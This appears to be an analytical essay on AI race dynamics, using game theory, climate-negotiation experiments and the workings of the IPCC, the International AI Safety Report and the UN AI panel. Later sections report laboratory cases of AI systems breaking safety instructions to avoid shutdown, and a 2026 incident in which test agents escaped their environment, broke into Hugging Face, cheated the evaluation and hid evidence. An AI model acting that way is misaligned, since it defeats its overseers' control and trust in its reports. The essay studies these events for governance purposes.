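Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, find the same two cases in a more general model. Exactly one of two countries develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for people on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. A careful country has a probability x, below one half, of winning against a rival that hurries. If either country hurries, both suffer a harm c. Hurrying benefits a country with a careful rival when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, where 0.5 − x is the extra chance of winning it gets by hurrying and A − B is how much better it is to win than to lose.

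They then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI progress along the way. Cooperation becomes easier if AGI is likely to take many rounds and steady development brings high returns, because a country that cheats loses those returns. Both countries have the same beliefs about the risks and rewards throughout. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation, and the example of the sceptical state suggests it is a serious one.

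*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an older and much-cited paper, models a race in which states can also choose how careful to be. Each of n teams has a random ability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus s, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it builds the AI without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds it without a disaster, where e measures how much the teams dislike each other's success.

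If no team knows its own ability or its rivals', each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. With μ at 1 and complete enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. In this model, then, the risk is lower when there are fewer competitors and when losing is less frightening.

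In the same model, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams know each other's abilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. This result may not apply to governments that exchange information, since the teams choose once and can never respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate and the risk grows with how far the leading firm gets ahead of that research. Hiding new capabilities until release makes restraint harder to sustain in this model, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts. Openness therefore probably helps when states can respond to what they learn, but may do harm when they can't.

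Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are possible when it is intermediate, and only restraint is stable when it is high. These results apply to strategies in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. In the two-state game above, it remains stable for both states to race at any p, because the game assumes that any racing brings the same risk, so a state cannot reduce the danger by stopping alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can reduce the danger by stopping, because a rival that takes the lead will also want to avoid a disaster and may slow down as well.

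Two papers about states differ on the same assumption and reach almost opposite conclusions. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. They assume that a racing state has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and that a pausing state has none. Because a state that pauses might still win (which makes sense only if the pause is temporary), pausing makes the world safer even when its rival races. Under their formulas, if two equal states compete for a winner-takes-all prize and the technology is fairly predictable, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. At about 8.9 times, a state would pause even if its rival raced. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors have posts at the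 Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger catastrophe does not deter states from racing. Each state would suffer the catastrophe whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a state compares waiting with deploying. The same happens in the worked game when the rival races. The payoffs are 2 − 20p for racing and −1 − 20p for not racing, so racing stays ahead by 3 whatever p is. Tan concludes that even a smaller disaster beforehand would not slow the competitors.

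Tan models a race that has already begun and in which the loser gets almost nothing, whereas Abraham and colleagues model countries deciding whether to start one. Fear of a disaster can therefore keep two states from starting a race more easily than it can stop one. Tan suggests making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize. Sharing the prize also works in the two-state game. If the payoff from racing alone were 4 instead of 6, each state would match the other's restraint whenever p was at least 0.05, so a government that was only mildly worried about AI could agree to hold back.

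### An experiment with catastrophe thresholds

People do not always behave as game theory predicts, so experiments with real money are useful. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy chips for a common pool, up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each group member, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a much larger sum. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. The instructions did not mention climate change.

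Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. Another ten knew the threshold, but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. A third ten knew the loss, but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. The last ten knew neither value. A computerised spinning wheel determined the unknown values after the students had paid.

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 reached it, including all ten that were unsure about the size of the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one student contributed much less than promised. The groups that did not know the threshold contributed about half as much, an average of 77 and 80 chips compared with 151 and 156. Sixteen of those 20 groups contributed so little that a loss was certain. The other four still faced at least an 80% chance of a loss, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

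Students who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, averaging about 166 chips against 150, and pledged slightly more. But 82% of those who were unsure only about the threshold gave less than they had pledged, as did 75% of those who were unsure about both. When the threshold was known, 98% gave at least what they had pledged.

The payoffs explain most of this. If the group needs 150 chips and every other student has bought 15, a student who buys fewer causes everyone, including that student, to lose €15. If the threshold might be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range reduces the chance of a loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays. An expensive chip therefore costs the buyer €1 and returns €0.20, but is worth €2 to the group, so the unknown threshold turns the coordination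 game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed only if the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough, and their experiments supported this. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the real climate threshold would have to fall to nearly zero, which he thought impossible. But *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which later reviewed such experiments, reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none at all.

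Whether the result carries over to AI depends on what governments would be agreeing to do. If the choice is to race or hold back, uncertainty about p resembles uncertainty about the size of the students' loss, which did not hurt cooperation. A government that thought p was equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35 should behave as if it were 0.20. But most of the agreements under discussion would require governments to decide how much slower to go, or how much testing is enough, which puts them in the position of the students with an unknown threshold. Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of an AI system, so each government can tell itself that one more model, or one week less of testing, will probably make no difference.

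Governments can pick a threshold, and several proposals for AI rely on one. An agreed threshold would make cheating easier to see, but governments would still be tempted to cheat because the real danger might begin well above or below it. The students also failed despite setting their own targets.

AI has the advantage of involving fewer players than climate change does. If two people played the students' game, with the same requirement per person, the threshold would lie somewhere between 20 and 40 chips. Each extra chip would reduce the chance of a loss by five percentage points and be worth €0.80 to its buyer, instead of €0.20. That is still €0.20 less than an expensive chip costs, but the chip would be worth buying if the possible loss were above €19 instead of €15. Two states that share a severe danger may therefore cope with an unknown threshold much better than ten or 190 would.

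In other ways the experiment was easier than AI diplomacy. All the students knew that a threshold existed and what range it lay in, and nobody could win anything from the others by holding back. Governments disagree about whether AI has a catastrophic threshold at all, and some expect to gain power over their rivals by developing AI further.

Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that climate negotiators should stop relying on fear of catastrophe and change the payoffs, for example by restricting trade with countries that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did. In the ten-country game, a country always gains 4.5 by staying out of a coalition that would cut without it, so once enough countries had joined, any penalty above 4.5 would bring in the rest. In the two-state game at p = 0.05, a penalty above 2 on a lone racer would make mutual restraint stable. The trade sanctions that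 Trager and others have proposed for AI would work this way if the countries imposing them had enough economic weight.

### Why AI may be harder

A state gives up more by holding back on AI than by cutting emissions. In the climate game, clean technology could solve the problem without a treaty, because every country would cut emissions if the cost of a cut fell below 1. In the AI game, better technology makes restraint harder, because a state gains more from racing when the systems are more useful. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy. Some of that value would come from wider use of existing models, which need not stop if states hold back at the frontier, but governments and investors may not draw that distinction.

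A lead in AI also brings a military advantage, whereas a country that free rides on emissions cuts saves money but gains no weapon against the countries that make them. Roberts and colleagues point out that the same technical breakthrough in AI can bring both economic and security benefits, which makes states doubt each other's intentions. Measures taken for security can then damage the trust that an agreement would need. When the UN Security Council first met to discuss AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate complained that American export controls on chips undermined the prospects for international cooperation. In the two-state game, this rivalry is why a state that holds back while the other races gets −1 rather than just a smaller share of the gains.

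Governments also find it harder to see what other countries are doing on AI than on climate change. They can count greenhouse gases in tonnes and estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns. AI capability has no comparable unit, and a company can use its strongest model internally for months before anyone outside knows about it. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) similarly contrasts AI development, which takes place inside data centres, with nuclear weapons tests, which leave traces in the ground and the air. A state that cannot tell whether a rival is limiting its AI development will tend to think it more likely that the rival is not.

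The same post argues that climate cooperation gets easier with time, because damage accumulates visibly and countries can punish each other over decades of small decisions, whereas a race to AGI might be over after a single round. The argument about speed is sound, but the post is too hopeful about the climate. If worsening damage made each cut worth 2 to every country instead of 1, the stable coalition in the ten-country game would shrink from six to three, because three members would now be enough to make cutting worthwhile. Visible damage helps if it persuades countries to punish free riders or reveals a clear threshold. Still, countries have had decades to try different approaches to climate change, and they may not have that long with AI.

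Lastly, the harm from AI is less certain. In 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg wrote that countries universally agreed on the need to limit emissions. There is no such agreement about catastrophic risk from AI, even among specialists. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Estimates spread this widely will fall on both sides of almost any threshold like the 0.15 in the two-state game, and the estimates of two well-informed governments could easily do so too. Certainty about the harm might be enough to end free riding in the AI game, though it isn't in the climate game, so the lack of certainty matters more for AI.

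### Why AI may be easier

An AI agreement would need far fewer countries than a climate agreement. Even the most selective approach to the climate, suggested in VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, would mean negotiating with the twenty or so largest emitters. In the climate game, four countries benefit from the efforts of the other six, and each can hope to be one of the four. Two AI powers could not free-ride in this way, because both know that the agreement fails if either one races.

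The same reasoning applies to climate change when a single country is large enough to matter. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that if the world can avoid a catastrophe only with cuts from both China and the United States, each has a selfish reason to cut once it is confident that the other and enough smaller emitters will too. Single countries matter this much more often in AI. An AI regulator would also have to supervise only a few developers and their data centres, while climate policy has to reach power stations, farms, cars and home heating in every country.

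Frontier AI depends on large numbers of advanced chips, which are easier to count than ideas or lines of code. Monitoring them could show whether a state was preparing to race, and built-in controls might one day restrict what the chips can do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions. It assumes that winning the race is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and that the risk of catastrophe without coordination is about 10%. Cheating would then look rational only to a state that believed it had at least a 75% chance or so of winning, and two closely matched states could not both believe that. But the conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 1.5, and a government that expected to gain permanent dominance would value winning much more highly.

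These advantages may not last. Other countries or companies may learn to build equally dangerous systems, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a rational pause. This is a reason to negotiate early, while there are still few decisive actors.

Each state also has a selfish interest in controlling its own AI. A government that loses control of an AI system is likely to be among the first harmed, whereas a country that burns coal passes most of the damage on to others. Even a state determined to win the race doesn't want a weapon it can't control. Some precautions are therefore worth taking without any agreement, but a state in a close race may still risk skipping them if they are expensive or slow.

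In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumption behind racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, the United States has reason to race, but a race might also provoke a war between great powers, end with the developers losing control, or undermine liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which both sides would prefer to cooperate if they could rely on each other.

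How high the risk must be for this to hold depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with winning. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a post on the internet forum LessWrong, gives a formula. It assumes that neither side gains or loses anything if neither builds superintelligence, that winning brings a benefit W, and that a disaster does harm D. Mutual restraint is then stable once the probability of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The formula does not include the harm of losing the race, because a state whose rival is holding back does not have to fear losing. Hawks emphasise that fear, but it explains only why a state might race against a rival that is already racing, which is not in dispute.

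The formula uses the preferences of whoever makes the decision, and leaders may not weigh the outcomes as a careful analyst would. A commenter on the post suggested that an ageing ruler might see superintelligence as the only way to live almost forever, and so accept a risk that would appal the public. Leaders may also trust their own engineers more than the evidence warrants, so that each leader assigns a high p to the rival's project and a low p to their own. Both would then race even though they sincerely agree that AI is dangerous.

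Agreement seems more likely on AI than on climate change if the leading governments come to believe that racing is very risky, and less likely otherwise. Under the payoffs assumed here, a scientific finding that raised both American and Chinese estimates of that risk from 5% to 20% would make it rational for the two countries to hold back together, but if it convinced only one of them, both would keep racing.

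## How scientific panels build a shared account of the evidence

Evidence that racing to develop AI is dangerous can restrain two rival governments only if both believe it, and each tends to discount research from the other or from companies with a commercial interest. For this reason, Hassabis and others have called for an AI version of the IPCC. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, and a scientific panel at the UN now do part of that job. Neither has adopted the IPCC's unusual practice of having governments approve the summary of the science line by line.

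### How the IPCC gets governments to accept a text

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments belong to it. Volunteer scientists assess published research for it in cycles of six or seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The IPCC does no research of its own. The volume on physical climate science published in August 2021 is a typical assessment.

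Work on the report began in May 2017, when experts drafted an outline at a scoping meeting. Governments approved the outline that September, which gave them a say in the questions the report would address but not in its findings. Governments and observer organisations then nominated authors, and the scientists who lead the working group chose among the nominees, aiming for a balance of regions and disciplines. The authors wrote a first draft for outside experts to review, and a second for both experts and governments. They had to respond to each of the reviewers' 78,007 comments, and separate review editors checked that they had. Finally, the authors condensed more than 2,000 pages into a summary for policymakers of a few dozen pages.

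IPCC authors express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary. A confidence level, from "very low" to "very high", reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. When they can estimate a probability, they use "likely" for at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "extremely likely" for at least 95%. Governments can therefore track how the findings change from one report to the next. In 1995 the IPCC reported a "discernible" human influence on the climate. It judged it "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013 that people had caused most of the recent warming. In 2021 it called human influence on the warming unequivocal.

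In the last step, approval, government delegates meet the authors for a week or two and go through the summary sentence by sentence. A sentence passes only when no government still objects. Delegates can ask the authors to clarify, soften or delete a sentence, but the authors can refuse any wording that does not match the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing. This makes it hard for a government to insert a false sentence, though it can still weaken or remove a true one.

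A government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it later as the work of foreign activists, because its own delegates agreed to every line and saw every other delegation do the same. Approving a summary together brings governments closer to a common understanding than reading a report separately, although a delegate may accept a sentence that ministers at home do not believe.

Approval does not bind governments completely. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. They withheld their endorsement but did not put forward a rival account of the science.

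Approval takes time, and some content is lost in the process. The 2021 volume took four years from scoping to publication. The word "discernible" was a compromise, reached after Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted stronger language. In 2014, delegates in Berlin removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some governments feared that others would use the groupings against them in negotiations. The charts stayed in the longer report, which far fewer people read. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that approval has become harder as climate politics has grown more heated. At several meetings in 2024 and 2025, governments could not agree on when the next set of reports should be ready.

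### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley wanted an assessment much faster than that. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had shared the Turing Award, to chair one, and provided the staff. He was to summarise existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage them. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, published an interim version within seven months. DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) gives the chair "ultimate responsibility" for the text.

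Bengio recruits the writers of the International AI Safety Report. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. The second edition, published in February 2026, brought together over 100 experts, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN (International AI Safety Report, 2026). The first edition had advisers from both the United States and China.

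Press accounts often describe these countries as backing the report, but their backing is weak because no government has to accept any particular sentence. The United States commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version. The report lost a prominent supporter but still came out on time with its text intact. In the IPCC, an objection from one large country could have delayed the summary for days or removed part of it.

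The first full edition appeared in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second just before the summit in India. In between, the team published shorter updates in October and November 2025. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports the team's explanation that AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up. The second edition runs to 220 pages and makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect it to lead to treaties at the Indian summit, but that informal coordination counts too.

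### The UN panel and its Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where the panel presents its findings. Like the IPCC, the panel assesses existing research and does not prescribe policy. Its mandate covers AI's opportunities and risks but excludes military uses, which leaves out much of the rivalry that makes governments reluctant to restrain AI development.

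More than 2,600 people from 140 countries were candidates for the panel, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 of them for three years, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The members come from 37 countries, and no country has more than two. The United States has two despite voting against the appointments, and China and Germany also have two each. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

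Governments chose the members, but they cannot change what the members write. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. Negotiators disagreed about this arrangement. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations article that his side wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep big technology companies at a distance, but four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology firms.

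Poorer countries had a reason to want more influence. The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. A government without an institute to test models has to rely on others' assessments of what they can do. It may accept an assessment more readily from a body it helped to appoint than from a company or a foreign power.

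The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards. The report is a useful survey, but it shows signs of haste. The executive summary describes over 60% of jobs in 2018 as new since 1945, while the economy chapter gives roughly 60%, for the United States only and since 1940. The reference list includes the same edition of the International AI Safety Report twice. IPCC reviewers would probably have caught both errors.

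The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, less than a week after the report came out. The second will be in New York in May 2027, when the panel's next annual report is due, according to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The IPCC's findings go to governments already negotiating under a climate treaty, but the Global Dialogue has no treaty to apply or amend, so no government has a duty to respond to the panel's findings.

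The two AI bodies are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and the UN report cites the International AI Safety Report for some of its central claims, including that the public depends largely on developers' goodwill for assurance that models are safe. Agreement between the two is therefore only slightly better evidence than either alone. Bengio also campaigns in his own name. Two days after the UN panel published a brief on loss of control, he said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the leading companies offer "no convincing technical solutions" to catastrophic risks. He may well be right, but a government that distrusts him now has a reason to discount both bodies.

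### Loss of control in the two accounts

The second International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, the report judged that current systems were not capable enough for this, though they were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer on their own. It also noted that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough, given how bad they would be, to deserve serious attention now.

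In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act. It said there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and cited laboratory cases where systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It described keeping advanced agents controllable as an unsolved problem. The panel gave no confidence levels and said little about experts who think the danger is overstated. Its chapter on evidence gaps does not include loss of control among the seven example areas, from productivity to biological weapons, where it cannot yet draw firm conclusions.

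One reason may be how the panel reaches agreement. Ressa told reporters that the panel had been deliberately cautious and had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). But members affirm only the report as a whole and are not expected to endorse every point. Although the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, a reader cannot tell whether 39 members or 25 would have endorsed the sentence about growing risk.

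The panel returned to the subject on 21 September, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI that summer escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up*. The panel's brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, concludes that the agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation and conceal the evidence, a goal nobody had given them.

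The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers two readings of this in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the announcement of the brief. The immediate lesson is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The graver concern is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. A better-isolated test environment would fix the problem if poor security was the only cause, but if training is at fault, a more capable agent might understand the new environment and plan a way around it. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable.

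The brief also defines loss of control differently, as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. OpenAI did eventually stop its agents, so the incident does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, but it arguably meets the UN panel's, at least for the days when the agents were at large. Someone comparing the two bodies might conclude that they disagree about the danger, when the difference is partly in how they define the term.

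The IPCC's vocabulary could make this much clearer. In an illustrative version, which neither body has published, a panel might state with high confidence that agents trained by current methods sometimes pursue goals their developers did not assign, and with medium confidence that better isolation would have prevented this break-in. It would also report that experts disagree about whether any existing method could control much more capable agents. Governments could accept the first two statements while still arguing about the third.

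### Where the comparison with climate science fails

AI evidence goes out of date much faster than climate evidence. Work on the first International AI Safety Report finished on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out the next month, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were strong enough for Bengio to add a note about them. By the time he presented the report in Paris in early February, people were talking about a race set off by DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese model, as Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) described. The UN panel's July report relied on laboratory evidence that AI systems break safety instructions, and later that month OpenAI disclosed a real-world case. On a four-year timetable like the IPCC's, an AI report published in late 2026 would follow an outline written in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

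Findings that AI models cannot do something go out of date fastest, sometimes with the next release. Later models will rarely disprove a finding that a model can do something, such as find serious flaws in widely used software. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI handles one result about the limits of models well. In tests of AI research engineering, agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. The panel warns that these results are a lower bound on what agents can do, because models have since improved. The International AI Safety Report's statement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control should have come with a similar warning, ideally with a date for checking it again.

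Both bodies have responded to the problem of speed by publishing shorter documents between their main reports. The UN brief came out about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is very fast for an international body, but it appeared as an "advance unedited version". The Council on Foreign Relations points out that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Publishing sooner seems worth the reduced scrutiny if governments treat a brief as provisional and the next annual report corrects its mistakes, but not if a government makes an expensive decision based on a brief that the panel later withdraws.

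Climate science and AI also differ in who holds the evidence. Public agencies collect most climate data, from weather stations, ships and satellites, and scientists in any country can check it. AI companies hold much of the important evidence about AI, including internal test results, records of how people use their products, and the models themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that these companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. OpenAI's agents, for example, ran on the company's own computers, so the public knew only what OpenAI, Hugging Face and a few invited outside investigators had published.

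The obvious remedy is to give independent scientists more access. Some checks need a great deal of access, such as training a simple program, called a classifier, to judge from a model's internal activity whether its answers are honest. Companies could also release anonymised statistics on how people use their models, though there is no common standard for this yet. A scientific panel cannot demand any of this, but it could publish a list of the data it requested from each company and did not get. Governments could then at least see which conclusions rest on a company's own account. Only governments can compel disclosure, and the companies' home governments are best placed to do so.

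AI also has no measure comparable to the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Scientists have measured that concentration on Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, and it has risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 420. Anyone with the right instrument gets the same answer, and scientists can estimate how much warming a given increase will cause. The IPCC's 2021 volume estimated, with a probability of at least 66%, that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C.

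The UN panel uses the best substitutes available. One is Epoch's index, which combines about 40 tests of AI ability into a single score. The leading score rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. The other is the time horizon measured by METR, an independent evaluator. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete on its own. It doubled every 6.6 months before October 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards. Both measures show that progress has sped up. But the first has no natural unit, the second covers mainly software and research tasks, and METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The larger gap is that nobody can say how much a doubling of the time horizon raises the chance of losing control. The IPCC's range of 2.5 to 4°C provides that step from measurement to harm for climate change.

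When a panel has no good measure of a risk, it can still measure what experts believe about it. The UN panel's economics chapter describes an exercise in which forecasters estimated American productivity growth around 2030. The economists' median forecast was about 1.2% a year, rising to about 2% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained when all the forecasters assumed the same pace of AI progress, so they disagreed mainly about how the economy would respond and much less about how good AI would become. A minister can use this finding to decide which question to fund research on.

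The panels could treat loss of control in the same way. They could ask a few hundred researchers, from companies and universities in many countries, to suppose that by 2028 agents can work unsupervised for a month, and to estimate the chance that developers lose control of one and cannot regain it within a week. The panels would publish all the answers and the main reasons behind the high and low ones. The wording published so far is looser. The 2026 International AI Safety Report calls it "plausible" that progress by 2030 slows, continues at its present pace or speeds up dramatically, according to BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*. That is honest, but it gives a government little help in deciding which to prepare for. The experts could all be wrong, and those who work for AI companies have an interest in the answer, but a government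 could at least compare its own estimate with theirs.

### Did the IPCC change policy?

IPCC reports have come shortly before several major decisions. The first, in 1990, preceded the UN climate convention of 1992, and the second preceded the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The clearest case is probably the 2018 report on 1.5°C, which concluded that global carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to keep warming near that level. That same month, the British government asked its official climate advisers whether to tighten its target. They recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made it law in June 2019. Many other governments then adopted similar targets.

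It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the IPCC, because we cannot observe a world without it, so scholars have mostly relied on case studies. Mitchell, Clark and colleagues compared many assessments in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006) and found that an assessment tends to influence people who see it as relevant to their decisions, scientifically credible and fair to their own concerns. They also found that taking part in the process often mattered as much as the finished text. These findings support the UN panel's broad membership and count against relying on a report that most governments first see when it is published.

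The effect on emissions has been much weaker than on targets. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990, while the IPCC moved from hinting cautiously at the cause to being certain of it. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that a good balance between science and politics can spur countries to act together. That seems true of promises, but the record on actual cuts is closer to the ten-country game, in which agreement on the facts did not end free riding.

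Even if a panel were no better at persuading governments about AI, it might achieve more, because shared beliefs can do more to produce restraint in this field. But each government must also see that the other holds those beliefs, and the UN panel's reports cannot show this because no government has to accept them. Governments could show it by approving the text line by line, at least for a short list of the most important findings. If American and Chinese delegates publicly agreed to one sentence about how likely developers are to lose control of their systems, each government would learn something about the other that it could not learn from independent experts. The American government voted against appointing the panel, so it is unlikely to negotiate such a sentence at the UN soon.

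## How governments agree on principles, and what the texts say

IPCC authors can refuse any wording that their evidence does not support. Nobody has that power over a political declaration, so its wording depends on what governments are willing to endorse.

### How a host gets others to sign

The host government usually writes the first draft of a joint declaration and sends it to the other governments weeks or months before the meeting. Their officials propose changes and put square brackets around words they dispute. Officials resolve most of these disputes by finding wording that everyone accepts, and ministers argue about the rest. The procedure favours the host, because its wording stays unless another government takes the trouble to oppose it.

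In a body that works by consensus, such as the G20, any member can hold up the whole text, so negotiators tend to add qualifying phrases until every member accepts the text. This seems to have happened to the Carolina Principles, which G20 ministers adopted in North Carolina on 2 September 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and co-host, had planned to ask countries to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", according to prepared remarks that Reuters saw and GDN Online reported. In the final text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers only "aim to" focus new regulation on novel considerations that existing law cannot adequately address. They also aim to apply existing sector rules "where appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times. This wording lets a government justify a new law on AI agents by calling the problem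 novel, or oppose one by saying that existing law covers it.

Alternatively, the host can settle the text with a few allies and leave it open for others to sign. The host then does not need to satisfy governments that stay out, though these may be the ones that matter most. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway did this with the call to keep AI under human control, which 22 leaders signed on 21 September 2026. Even so, they left room for governments that had not yet signed. Stubb told Politico that he personally preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN would run it, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman"* (2026). The text therefore mentions only "an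 international institution".

### From the OECD to New Delhi

The OECD principles of May 2019 were the first on AI that a large group of governments adopted together. The OECD's 36 members and six other countries agreed that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, and be transparent, robust and safe, and that someone should be accountable for it. The G20 adopted these aims a month later.

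The aims were easy to accept partly because similar lists already existed. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 documents setting out AI principles from governments, companies and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84. The documents also differed on what the shared principles meant, why they mattered and how to put them into practice.

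OECD members revised their principles in May 2024, adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This comes close to Burnham's idea of human control, although the members included no test for it. The principles' definition of an AI system has also influenced law. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both use almost the same wording, which gives regulators in many countries a similar idea of what their rules cover.

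At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This was strikingly direct for a text that both the United States and China signed. But the signatories promised little beyond further research and cooperation, and they noted that national approaches might differ.

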